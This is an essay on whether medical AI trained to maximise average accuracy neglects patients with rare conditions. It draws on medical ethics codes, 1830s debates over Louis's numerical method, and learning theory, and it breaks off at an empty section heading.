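# Average accuracy and the individual patient in medical AI

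## What does it mean for a medical AI to be best on average?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from the records of past patients to diagnose disease, predict deterioration or suggest treatment for new ones. Fard, Azhir, Rezaii and colleagues (2025), in *An N-of-1 Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem for Precision Medicine*, count more than 1,200 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the middle of 2025, up from two in 2015. Developers usually compare versions of a system by how often each one is right across all patients. A system can do well on that measure but badly for people with uncommon conditions, because there are too few of them to affect the total much. People disagree about whether this is a moral fault or simply a consequence of helping as many people as possible.

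### A patient whom the warning system missed

*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) opens with the case of a healthy 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. She had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs that keeps enough oxygen from reaching the blood. Scans showed damage to both lungs, her blood cultures grew no bacteria, and tests for autoimmune disease did not reveal a cause. As she approached multi-organ failure, her doctors considered a lung transplant and ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. After consulting specialists in infectious disease and rheumatology, they suspected a very rare reaction to the drug, but the hospital's AI early-warning system never issued an alert.

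The paper attributes this silence to the system's training. The system had learned about ARDS mostly from patients with sepsis, pneumonia or injuries, and it relied on the signs such patients show, like rising inflammatory markers and positive cultures. This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no data from the system to confirm it. The paper also does not name the system or say what happened to the woman or what an earlier alert would have changed. The case illustrates how such a failure could happen, but it should not be used to support a stronger claim.

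The reaction is rare. Ahmadi, McArthur and colleagues (2025), in *Trimethoprim-Sulfamethoxazole and Acute Respiratory Failure in Adolescents and Young Adults*, searched 21 years of Ontario health records for people aged 10 to 24 who had just started the drug (Bactrim is a brand name). Within 30 days, 15 of 44,801 had gone to hospital with acute respiratory failure. That was about one more case for every 4,000 to 5,000 users than among similar patients on other common antibiotics. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and the risk relative to amoxicillin could be anything from barely higher to nearly eight times as high. Most people in the study took the drug for about a week, while acne treatment often lasts three. Anyone training a machine to recognise this reaction would face the same shortage of cases, and some of these 15 patients would probably have fallen ill on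 any antibiotic.

Azhir and colleagues go on from the young woman's case to criticise medical AI in general for what they call the average patient fallacy, a systematic bias towards the most common kind of case and against cases that are rare but clinically critical. They describe classical machine learning as "unapologetically utilitarian" because it seeks the greatest total benefit, even if a few people at the edge of the distribution are worse off as a result. Medicine, they say, centres on "the irreducible value of the individual case". *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital page that the same group wrote for lay readers, describes a collision between two worldviews.

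The paper's position is milder than its slogan. It accepts that vaccination programmes rightly put common pathogens first, that emergency triage must move typical patients through quickly, and that a pandemic may call for utilitarian calculation. It would even keep optimisation for the whole population as the default in routine screening. But it considers neglecting rare cases indefensible when a life is at stake, when the case could teach medicine something new, or when the patients belong to a group that health care already underserves. This position is somewhat awkward because one of the paper's own examples of harm comes from screening for diabetic eye disease, which looks like the kind of routine programme the default covers.

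### Training for the average

The charge that a medical AI is utilitarian makes better sense as a claim about the goal developers set when they train the model, because software has no moral theory. That goal can be stated exactly.

Developers usually build medical AI with supervised learning. They collect past cases, each of which pairs what the record holds about a patient (age, blood tests, a scan) with the right answer, such as a diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to bring the model's answers on the past cases as close as possible to the right ones. Developers measure closeness with a loss function, which assigns each answer a penalty that is zero for a perfect answer and larger for a worse one. *Empirical Risk Minimization*, a set of course notes from McGill University,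 describes the aim as finding the parameters that minimise the number of mistakes.

With $n$ training cases, the rule is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest mean loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about patient $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $L$ is the penalty. This is average-loss training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation. Azhir and colleagues write the same rule as an expected value over the whole patient population, which the training cases stand in for. Every patient enters the sum once with the same weight, $1/n$, regardless of how ill she is or how many others resemble her.

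The simplest loss function assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The mean loss is then the share of patients the model gets wrong, and average accuracy is the share it gets right, with every patient counting equally. In practice, developers tend to train models with smoother penalties that also take account of the model's confidence, and then use accuracy to compare the finished models. Training therefore does not strictly maximise accuracy, but the training loss and accuracy are both unweighted averages over patients, and the criticism is about unweighted averaging.

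The problem with average accuracy is that it puts a miss for one patient and a hit for another into the same sum. Massachusetts General Hospital's lay page opens with a poor analogy for this, a joke about a biostatistician who shoots once to the left of a duck and once to the right, and so hits it on average. A loss function would count both shots as misses, and they would not cancel out.

Researchers also evaluate newer systems mainly on accuracy. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies of language models in health care, which found that 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% looked at fairness and 1.2% at calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a systematic review of 187 studies, found similar shares, with 94.1% measuring accuracy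 and 2.7% measuring calibration and uncertainty. In many of these studies, accuracy is not an average over real patients, since half of the ophthalmology studies used invented patients or questions with no case attached, and only 5% of the studies in the larger review used data from real care.

### The likeness to utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. As the textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* explains, utilitarians judge an option by its outcome, judge the outcome by the well-being of the people in it, and give a given amount of well-being the same value whoever enjoys it. They then add up. On the version known as average utilitarianism, the better of two options is the one with the higher mean well-being. If $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, it tells us to choose the option that maximises

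$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Now let $a_i$ be 1 if the model is right about patient $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. Average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

The two expressions have the same form, with accuracy in place of well-being. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) makes the same observation about search engines and recommender systems, whose designers also judge them by a mean over users. Diaz also points out that the choice between average and total, which philosophers debate at length, makes no difference here. Both models are tested on the same patients, so dividing by $n$ cannot change which one scores higher.

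In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) set out the assumptions needed to treat average accuracy as average well-being. Each person's well-being must consist in receiving a correct prediction, a correct prediction must be worth the same to everyone, the prediction must itself be the decision, and everyone must carry equal weight. Under these assumptions, correct predictions are a scarce good, and whoever picks the model decides who gets them. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that weighting everyone equally is itself a moral choice.

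The assumptions are strong, and the second is plainly false in medicine, where one correct answer can save a patient's life and another can spare a patient a repeat blood test. A utilitarian may therefore object to average accuracy too. Critics who call average accuracy utilitarian are right that it adds up results across patients, but that leaves open whether it adds up the right quantity.

Average accuracy goes up whenever a new model is right about one more patient and does no worse for anyone else, a merit its critics tend to overlook. Economists call this the Pareto property, and Diaz notes that the mean has it but the median does not. Every patient therefore counts toward the average, however unusual they are. The difficulty starts when a model can do better for some patients only by doing worse for others.

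### Two models and 10,000 patients

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a given condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or system correctly identifies. Azhir and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 87.2% for a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, meaning it finds about 87 of every 100 people who have the disease in more than mild form. Because that figure is an average over all those people, the program could miss many cases of a rare variant with little effect on it. A rare-case patient is one whose condition or presentation is uncommon in the system's training data.

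Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare condition. The hospital must choose between two models. Model A is right for 95% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. Model B is right for 94% of the common cases and 70% of the rare ones.

| | Patients | Errors with model A | Errors with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,900 | 495 | 594 |
| Rare cases | 100 | 80 | 30 |
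| All | 10,000 | 575 | 624 |
| Average accuracy | | 94.25% | 93.76% |

Model A's average accuracy is about half a percentage point higher than model B's. A makes 99 fewer errors than B on common cases and 50 more on rare ones. If being right about a rare case means naming the condition, A's sensitivity for that condition is 20% and B's is 70%. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would not see these differences between common and rare cases.

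One percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 99 patients on the common cases but only one patient on the rare cases. B's fifty-point lead on the rare condition therefore amounts to 50 patients, fewer than the 99 from A's one-point lead on the common cases. A model that got 95% of the common cases right and missed every rare patient would score 94.05%, still higher than B.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have found real models whose ranking changes from one group of patients to another. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes work by Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them in another. Some of the best chest X-ray models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second, even though their overall average was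 good. Some models that improved overall diagnosis did worse for patients with disease of the lining of the lungs. The researchers used an algorithm designed to find such groups, so the 75% shows how severe the problem can be but is little evidence of how often it occurs. The study also looks at models moved between hospitals, which is a different problem from rarity.

### Adding up, and what each patient stands to lose

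Choosing A because 99 is more than 50 is a form of aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across different people to decide which option is better. *Types of Utilitarianism* lists aggregation among the defining commitments of utilitarianism. In its example, a utilitarian holds that preventing enough mild headaches would be better than saving one life, though the number might have to be enormous. Some philosophers reject aggregation. The 50 patients whom A fails and B would have helped do not benefit from the 99 correct answers that go to other people.

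Critics of aggregation often argue in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral reason to be helped or spared, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a version for health care in which a claim is stronger the more the person's health-related well-being would improve with help, and the worse off the person would be without it.

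Neither of these is the same as rarity. If an error on a common case means a second blood test, and an error on a rare case means that a young woman's lungs fail while her doctors look for an infection, then the 50 have much stronger claims than the 99. If instead the rare condition is a harmless rash and the common one is a heart attack, the 99 have the stronger claims, and A is the model to choose on any view. The table would be the same in both situations, because it counts each model's errors but not their effects on people.

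The charge in Azhir and colleagues combines three questions that can have different answers. The factual question is whether the systems now in use serve rare-case patients worse than others, and by how much. The formula shows that this could happen, but only measurement can show whether it does. The moral question is whether a hospital that installs model A wrongs the 50 or whether they are merely unlucky. A patient can be served badly without being wronged, for instance if no one could have built a model that served her better. The practical question is whether developers and hospitals should train with different weights, add safeguards around the model, leave things as they are or do something else. A hospital might have good reason to switch to B even if using A wrongs nobody, or it might decide that using A wrongs somebody but find that every available remedy is worse.

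The paper devotes several pages to the mathematical half of the charge. For the medical half, it relies mostly on the principle that "every patient is owed the best possible care ...". Many doctors would agree with that, but it is less clear what it commits them to when the best possible care for one patient means worse care for another.

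## What does medicine hold that a doctor owes each patient?

Azhir and colleagues base the medical half of their case on the principle that every patient deserves the best possible care. Its most famous source is the Hippocratic Oath, which new Greek physicians swore before the gods of healing. Nobody knows who wrote it, though scholars often date it to the 4th century BCE, and most modern medical schools do not require it. In Michael North's 2002 translation, the doctor promises to choose diets that benefit his patients "according to my greatest ability and judgement" and to do them no harm or injustice. He also promises to enter every house for the benefit of the sick, but makes no promise about the health of the public.

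In the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (2017), first adopted in 1948 as a modern counterpart to the Hippocratic Oath, doctors pledge that their patient's health and well-being will be their first consideration. They also pledge to let nothing, including age, nationality and disease, come between their duty and their patient. The mention of disease is probably the closest these codes come to addressing rare conditions. A doctor who took less trouble over a patient because her illness was unusual would be breaking the pledge.

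Two further texts place the individual's interests above those of science and society. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, covers medical research on human beings. Its 2013 version put the rights and interests of research subjects above the goal of generating new knowledge (Reiter, 2024, *DoH2013 vs DoH2024*). The 2024 revision describes the purposes of research more fully, and now includes advancing public health, but still ranks them all below the rights and interests of the individual participant. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, extends the idea from research to medicine in general. It places the interests and welfare of the human being above the "sole interest of society or science".

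The word "sole" qualifies the individual's priority. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), a non-binding guide to the treaty, the individual has priority "in principle", society's interests come immediately after, and the general interest comes first in a few precisely defined situations. Under Article 3, states are to provide fair access to care, but only as far as their resources allow, and the drafters did not mean it to give patients a right they could enforce in court.

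These texts protect a patient whose case is rare less than one might expect, because they mostly require effort and loyalty. The Hippocratic doctor swears to do what his own ability allows, and the Council of Europe's guide measures a doctor's competence by the state of the art at the time. A careful doctor who misses a disease that almost nobody could have recognised has kept every one of these promises. The texts also don't settle the choice between the two imaginary models, A and B, in which A made 99 fewer errors on common cases and 50 more on rare ones. Article 2 settles conflicts between a person and society or science, but the 99 people A would spare an error are also patients, each with a first claim on some doctor.

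### Fried on personal care

Charles Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, defended the doctor's loyalty to the patient on philosophical grounds in *Medical Experimentation* (1974). His main subject was the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random and compare the results. Some defenders of trials called this fair because everyone has the same chance of getting the better treatment. Dove (2017), in *Book review*, quotes Fried's reply that these defenders have misidentified the burden. Each participant gives up care chosen only for her own good, because the design of the experiment now decides part of it. Equal odds do not make up for this loss, since everyone in the trial bears it whichever treatment she gets.

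Fried holds that patients have a right to personal care, even when respecting it means everyone gives up some advantage. He sees the doctor's basic job as preserving the patient's capacity to carry out a realistic plan of life. Doing this properly requires a relationship with four features: lucidity (the patient knows the relevant facts), autonomy (nobody deceives or forces her), fidelity (the doctor is loyal to her interests) and humanity (the doctor takes her "full human particularity" into account). He argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot supply any of this, because it trades one person's interests off against another's and has no theory of rights. On this view, a doctor who gave one patient less to raise the total health of all patients would not be doing a doctor's job. The underlying idea is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, which philosophers call the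 separateness of persons.

Fried accepts that his view may slow medical progress, but he thinks trust between patients and doctors is worth the delay. He does not condemn trials, but he wants researchers to tell patients everything and let them refuse.

Fried's argument applies only partly to medical AI. In a trial, a doctor may have an opinion about which treatment suits her patient but set it aside because the protocol requires it. A doctor can consult model A without setting aside her own judgment. She wants the right diagnosis for her patient, and a model tuned to the average may still be the best evidence she has. She would no longer be loyal to the patient if the hospital made her follow the model when she had reason to think the patient unusual, or if she stopped looking for such reasons. Fried's objection therefore applies more clearly to some ways of using a model than to how its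 developers trained it.

### Counting patients in Paris

French doctors argued over averages in the 1830s, when counting was the new technique. Pierre Louis, a physician at the hospital of La Pitié in Paris, promoted what he called the numerical method. In *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, published in English in 1834, he urged doctors to classify symptoms and post-mortem findings by how often they occurred. He also applied counting to treatments, particularly bloodletting, then a standard remedy for pneumonia.

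*Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a digest of foreign medical journals, reported on 78 of Louis's pneumonia patients. All had been bled, usually 10 to 15 ounces at a time, and 28 died. A reviewer of *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* quoted Louis's figures comparing patients by when they were first bled. Of 41 patients bled in the first four days, 18 (44%) died. Of 36 bled later, nine (25%) died. Louis called the result frightful. He considered and rejected other explanations, such as differences in age or severity of disease, and concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the course of pneumonia.

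The evidence is thin by modern standards. Louis had no group of patients who weren't bled, and if timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. But he had found something no doctor could have found by attending closely to one patient, because each patient who recovered after bleeding looked like a success.

The opposition culminated on 25 April 1837, when Risueño d'Amador argued against probability before the Royal Academy of Medicine in *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités appliqué à la médecine*. D'Amador, a Spanish-born professor at Montpellier, compared the numerical doctor to a marine insurer, who may know what share of ships will sink in a year but not which ones. The insurer doesn't need to know which ones because he is paid on the whole fleet, but a doctor has to treat the individual patient. D'Amador complained that numerical doctors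 had changed the purpose of medicine from curing this or that patient to curing as many as possible out of a given number, an aim he thought foreign to medicine. Critics of average-loss training now make a very similar complaint. Fernández-Guerrero et al. (2024), in *Revisión de un libro pionero sobre epidemias de Risueño de Amador (1829)*, call him a skilful polemicist and suggest he could count as a forerunner of qualitative research on epidemics.

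In 1838, an anonymous British reviewer of *Memoirs of the Medical Society of Observation, of Paris* took a middle position, praising Louis's method for the parts of medical science that allow calculation but opposing its "inconsiderate extension" to practice.

D'Amador was right that a frequency does not identify which patient will die, but it is harder to see what he would have had doctors do instead. Doctors must choose a treatment without knowing how the patient will respond, so loyalty to that patient gives them a reason to want Louis's figures. The alternative was the individual judgement that had kept doctors bleeding pneumonia patients for centuries.

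Claude Bernard, the French physiologist, also attacked averages in his *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865), but he wanted more exact science, whereas d'Amador had defended the doctor's art. He mocked a colleague who collected urine from a railway station urinal, used by travellers of many nations, to analyse the average European urine. He also imagined a surgeon who finds that two in five of his patients die after an operation for bladder stones. Bernard thought this ratio had no scientific meaning and gave no certainty about the next operation. He wanted the surgeon to find out why those patients had died. *Medical Knowledge and Statistical Methods in Early Nineteenth-Century France* explains that he believed medicine would remain conjectural as long as it relied on statistics, and that he urged doctors to identify precise causes. His advice is good when the cause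 can be found, but it does not help much with a patient who needs the operation this week.

### What a trial average hides

Louis's side largely won. Under evidence-based medicine, which spread through the profession in the 1990s, doctors should base treatment on the best available research, above all randomised trials. David Sackett and colleagues (1996) defined it in *Evidence Based Medicine* as a way of making decisions about individual patients, but the main result of a trial is usually an average difference between two groups.

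Richard Kravitz, Naihua Duan and Joel Braslow argued in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages* (2004) that a modest average benefit can be a mixture of large benefits for some patients, little for many and harm for a few. Suppose a drug extends the lives of one patient in ten by 24 months, shortens the lives of another one in ten by 14 months, and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is one month, which no patient experiences. Kravitz and colleagues traced such differences to four things that vary between patients: their risk of getting worse without treatment, their response to it, their vulnerability to side effects, and how much they care about the various outcomes. A doctor who applies the average to everyone will treat some patients who should go without and may deny treatment to others who would benefit.

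Azhir and colleagues give a real example from lung cancer. When doctors give tyrosine kinase inhibitors to everyone with the most common type of the disease, the drugs shrink tumours in about 10% of patients. Among patients whose tumours have a mutation in the EGFR gene, the figure is close to 70%. These patients make up 10% to 15% of cases in Western populations, so they alone could account for most of the average response. Once researchers knew about the mutation, doctors could test for it.

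The example supports the complaint about averages, but it also shows that doctors usually get past an average when researchers find a smaller group with a better one. Nobody can say in advance which three in ten patients with the mutation will not respond, and researchers needed enough patients to find the group. Kravitz and colleagues wanted researchers to keep running trials but design them so that doctors could tell who benefits. That is easier for a mutation in one tumour out of eight than for a drug reaction in one user out of several thousand.

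### Where medicine adds up openly

Medicine also has a tradition, just as real, of openly adding up outcomes across a population. Triage, the sorting of patients by priority when there are too many to treat at once, belongs only partly to this tradition. An emergency department ordinarily sees the most urgent cases first, which favours the patients with the most to lose. After a bombing or an earthquake, however, staff may give only comfort to someone who could survive with hours of surgery, because those hours could save several others.

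Vaccination programmes accept harm to a few people for the sake of many. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which paralyses about one person for every two to three million doses. Health authorities knew this but kept using the vaccine while they thought it necessary, because polio itself would have paralysed far more children. The United States switched entirely to an injected vaccine without this risk in 2000, two decades after the wild virus had stopped spreading there.

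Screening involves a similar trade-off. In *The Benefits and Harms of Breast Cancer Screening*, an independent British panel under Michael Marmot (2012) estimated that inviting 10,000 women to regular mammograms for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer, but also leads doctors to diagnose 129 cancers that would never have troubled the women who had them. Most of those women go through treatment they don't need. The panel judged that the programme does enough good to continue, and said that women should hear about both numbers.

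Health economists add up benefits across patients using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of one, based on how people rate living in that state, and death counts as zero. A treatment that gives a patient four more years at a quality of 0.75 produces three QALYs. If it costs £60,000, that is £20,000 per QALY. For about two decades the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It set a limit because the budget is finite, and money spent on one patient's drug can't be spent on another patient's care. Under the basic rule, one extra year for one person is worth the same as a tenth of a year for each of ten people.

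Even NICE departs from this rule for some patients. It assesses certain treatments for very rare diseases in a separate programme, where the limit has started at £100,000 per QALY. Its basic rule also differs from average accuracy, because QALYs measure how much each patient gains. A hospital that defended model A on public health grounds would first have to work out how the errors affected patients.

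It is therefore hard to maintain that medicine as a whole rejects aggregation, and its codes do not support the claim. Doctors who take the Geneva pledge first dedicate their lives to the service of humanity. The World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022) makes individual patients the doctor's primary duty, but it also gives her a responsibility to the populations she serves and requires her to be a prudent steward of shared resources. The Physician Charter, which organisations representing more than half of American doctors have endorsed, puts patient welfare first and also commits doctors to "cost-effective management of limited clinical resources". Doctors argue about these wider duties, which suggests that the profession has not settled the question. Smith (2011) quotes the Charter's clause on resources to object to it. In the Catholic magazine *America*,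 physicians with a combined 110 years of practice and teaching resisted a proposal to base medical ethics on the needs of society, which they saw as one more step in depersonalising the experience of illness.

Some medical students today disagree along similar lines to d'Amador and Louis. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students about two imaginary AI systems, one that guides surgeons and one that plans treatment for kidney disease. All wanted proof that such a system helps. Given that proof, some thought a doctor should rely on it, because doctors ought to choose whatever is statistically least harmful. Others thought the doctor must also understand the system well enough to judge its advice and protect the individual patient from its mistakes. Some combined parts of both views. With so few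 students, all from one hospital, the study can't show how common either view is.

A more defensible claim is that medicine restricts who may weigh benefits to some people against benefits to others, and when. A health service may refuse to fund a drug because the money would do more good elsewhere, but a doctor who has the drug may not secretly withhold it from a patient for the same reason. Researchers may pursue knowledge that will help millions, provided that the people they study agree to take part. The distinction is not always so clear. For instance, the urge to save an identifiable person in danger at almost any cost, which ethicists call the rule of rescue, affects funding decisions as well as bedside care.

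### Does the duty reach the developer?

Whoever trains or buys a diagnostic system makes one choice for thousands of patients, most of whom they will never meet. Codes of medical ethics, as worded, do not bind these developers and buyers. The World Medical Association addresses its code to physicians and only encourages others in health care to adopt it. *Can a Patient-Centered Ethos Be Other-Regarding?* (Ruger, 2010) describes a similar tension in American health care, which leaves decisions to individual doctors and patients while its overall design increasingly depends on group solidarity.

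A good reason to treat the two roles differently is that the loyalty Fried describes is owed to a particular person. A doctor can put one patient first in each consultation, but a hospital choosing between models A and B cannot put all 10,000 first, because either choice fails some patients whom the other would have served. If the hospital owed each of them undivided loyalty, it would breach that duty whichever model it chose. It can owe them impartiality instead, though impartial people may still disagree about whether 99 small errors are worse than 50 grave ones.

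But the earlier choice shapes what the doctor can do. *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy* describes how rationing moved from price, to quiet limits on resources, to explicit rules, while the doctor changed from an entrepreneur into something like a bureaucratic official. A warning system can have a similar effect. If a busy ward comes to depend on alerts that the developer has tuned to the common case, a loyal doctor may never get the chance to act on her loyalty. Developers and hospitals could thus weaken the duty to each patient in practice, even if no doctor breaks it.

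So some of the duty has to pass to the people who make decisions for thousands of patients, in a form they can fulfil. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) divides responsibility between doctors and designers. Doctors are to blame if they fail to assess a system's performance or use it on the wrong patient. Designers are to blame if the system is not safe and effective enough, or if they do not make clear how far it can be trusted for particular groups of patients. On this account, whether better results overall can justify worse results for one group depends on one's theory of justice.

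The same article describes a University of Cambridge tool that helps to choose treatment for breast cancer. Its developers used data on almost a million women and left men out because the disease is rare in men and behaves differently in them. A man with breast cancer is worse off without the tool's help, but his doctor knows it is not meant for him and can look elsewhere. By contrast, the system used for the young woman whose lungs failed gave no warning, and her doctors could not tell whether it had found nothing wrong or had never been trained to detect her condition.

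## Why can a model that is best on average fail patients with rare conditions?

Azhir and colleagues argue that training a model to minimize average loss must, mathematically, lead it to neglect patients with rare conditions. Their argument about the training process is wrong as stated. A model trained this way can still perform poorly for these patients, but only in certain circumstances.

### How rare cases pull on training

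Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss for each patient in the training data. These rates of change make up the patient's gradient, which can be used to find which parameter changes would reduce her loss. The program then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss.

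Azhir and colleagues describe patients as a mixture of two clusters:

$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_c(x) + \pi\,p_r(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rare-case patients, which the paper takes to be far below 1%. The bell-shaped distributions $p_c$ and $p_r$ describe the findings of common and rare-case patients, each with its own typical values and spread. The paper then states that prevalence suppresses the rare group's pull on training:

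$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{rare}}[\nabla_\theta L]\big\| \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{common}}[\nabla_\theta L]\big\|$$

If 1% of patients have rare conditions, their combined influence on the model at the start of training is roughly one ninety-ninth that of all other patients combined. An untrained model is about equally wrong about everyone, so each patient has about the same influence.

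The inequality cannot hold in general, because the pulls change as the model improves. Common patients pull less once the model gets them right, while the rare-case patients it still fails go on pulling. At a minimum of the average loss, no small change in the parameters lowers the mean any further, so the total pull is zero:

$$(1-\pi)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{common}} + \pi\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rare}} = 0$$

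Here $L_{\text{common}}$ and $L_{\text{rare}}$ are the mean losses in each group. The two weighted pulls are now equal in size and opposite in direction, so the rare group's pull is not 99 times weaker than the common group's. The inequality can hold only if both pulls are zero, and in that case the common group does not outweigh the rare group.

Even when the pulls from different groups of patients balance, a model can serve one group much worse than another. Suppose a model consists of a single number, and the ideal value is 0 for each of 99 common patients and 100 for one rare-case patient. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, the average loss is lowest when the number is 1. Each common patient then pulls the number toward 0 with a force of 1, and the rare-case patient pulls it toward 100 with a force of 99, so the two sides balance. The model still serves the rare-case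 patient terribly, because it uses the same number for everyone.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) use a similar one-number example in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They also tracked real image classifiers during training on ten categories of picture, with one category cut to 1% of its usual size. A standard network got almost none of the scarce pictures right during about its first 60 passes through the data. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) links this kind of delay to an early phase in which the model gets worse on the scarce category.

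The delay matters if developers stop training too soon. In another experiment by Bachoc and colleagues, a network reached 99% accuracy overall after about 100 training passes but needed about 140 to reach 99% on the scarce category. Larger networks generally needed less extra training, but they still needed some. The experiments used everyday pictures, and the researchers mostly measured accuracy on the training images. The results therefore show that networks learn rare cases later, but not that a fully trained model will fail on new ones.

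Azhir and colleagues also say that the trained model approaches one trained only on patients with common conditions as the share of patients with rare conditions falls to zero. Bachoc and colleagues prove a similar result for the parameters, under certain conditions. But a small difference in parameters can make a large difference to a few patients. In one experiment, training on everyone instead of only the majority changed the parameters by about 0.6% of their overall size, and that change contained anything the network had learned specifically about the minority.

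### What the best possible model would do

Suppose that developers had unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any answer to any set of findings. Average accuracy would then be a sum over all possible sets of findings $x$:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_x P(x)\; P\big(f(x)\text{ is right} \mid x\big)$$

The model's answer for each $x$ can be chosen separately, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. That happens when the model gives the most probable answer for each set of findings. Statisticians call a model that does this the Bayes classifier. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes it as the best classifier that exists.

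This ideal model can give better answers for patients with one set of findings without giving worse answers for patients with other findings. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease with findings that nobody else shares, diagnosing it correctly raises average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Since even that small gain counts toward the average, the model that is best on average diagnoses that patient correctly.

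Azhir and colleagues compare the neglect of rare cases to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, because a disease's low prevalence lowers the probability that a patient has it. This adjustment is correct and isn't a bias, and it keeps the probability low only when the findings are weak evidence for the disease. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a finding is 10,000 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, a patient with the finding has about a 91% chance of having the disease.

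In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that a very simple method approaches this ideal for any distribution of patients. It finds the past cases most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote among them. As the data grow, it uses more cases, but a shrinking fraction of the total. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) proves a comparable result for large neural networks.

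These guarantees are about average accuracy in the limit of unlimited data. A model could be within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible overall accuracy and still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 0.1% of patients.

The ideal case requires a flexible model, enough examples to show which answer is most probable, and findings that make the rare disease the most probable answer in the people who have it. If any of these is missing, the model can fail patients with rare conditions. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) similarly divides a model's error in each group into bias (the model is too inflexible), variance (the sample is too small) and noise (the available information does not settle the answer).

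### Too little capacity

Suppose the common form of a disease raises a blood marker, the rare form lowers it, and healthy people are in between. A model that can use only one cut-off can catch only one of the two forms. If 99 patients have the common form and one has the rare form, the cut-off with the lowest average loss will miss the patient with the rare form. A model with two cut-offs could catch both forms.

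Large models can also run out of capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. They compare a model of limited size to someone packing a knapsack with the items worth most for the space they use. A small model recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and it began to improve only above about 30%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

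The 20% share was spread over 320,000 people, so each fact was rare and had little effect on the average. Memorising biographies is also very different from diagnosis. But the experiment does show that a model can fail to learn a whole body of material until the model's size or the material's share crosses a threshold, and that a small model's failure on rare material does not reliably predict how a larger one will perform.

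### Too few examples

Even a flexible model needs cases to learn from. If a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a hospital trains a model on 10,000 randomly chosen patients, the data have about a 37% chance of containing no cases. One or two cases are too few for the model to separate features of the disease from other features of those patients.

Chen and colleagues model each group's error as a floor plus an excess that shrinks as the number of cases from that group grows. If the excess falls with the square root of that number, as it often roughly does in statistics, a group with 100 cases has about ten times the excess error of an otherwise similar group with 9,900. Doubling the whole dataset reduces the excess for both groups but leaves the ratio unchanged, while collecting more cases from only the smaller group lowers the ratio.

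*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a starker result for arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a language model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after its initial training. Most diseases do follow patterns, so a model can learn something about a rare disease from more common, related diseases. The result therefore applies better to an unexpected drug reaction than to a rare form of pneumonia.

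### Findings shared with a common disease

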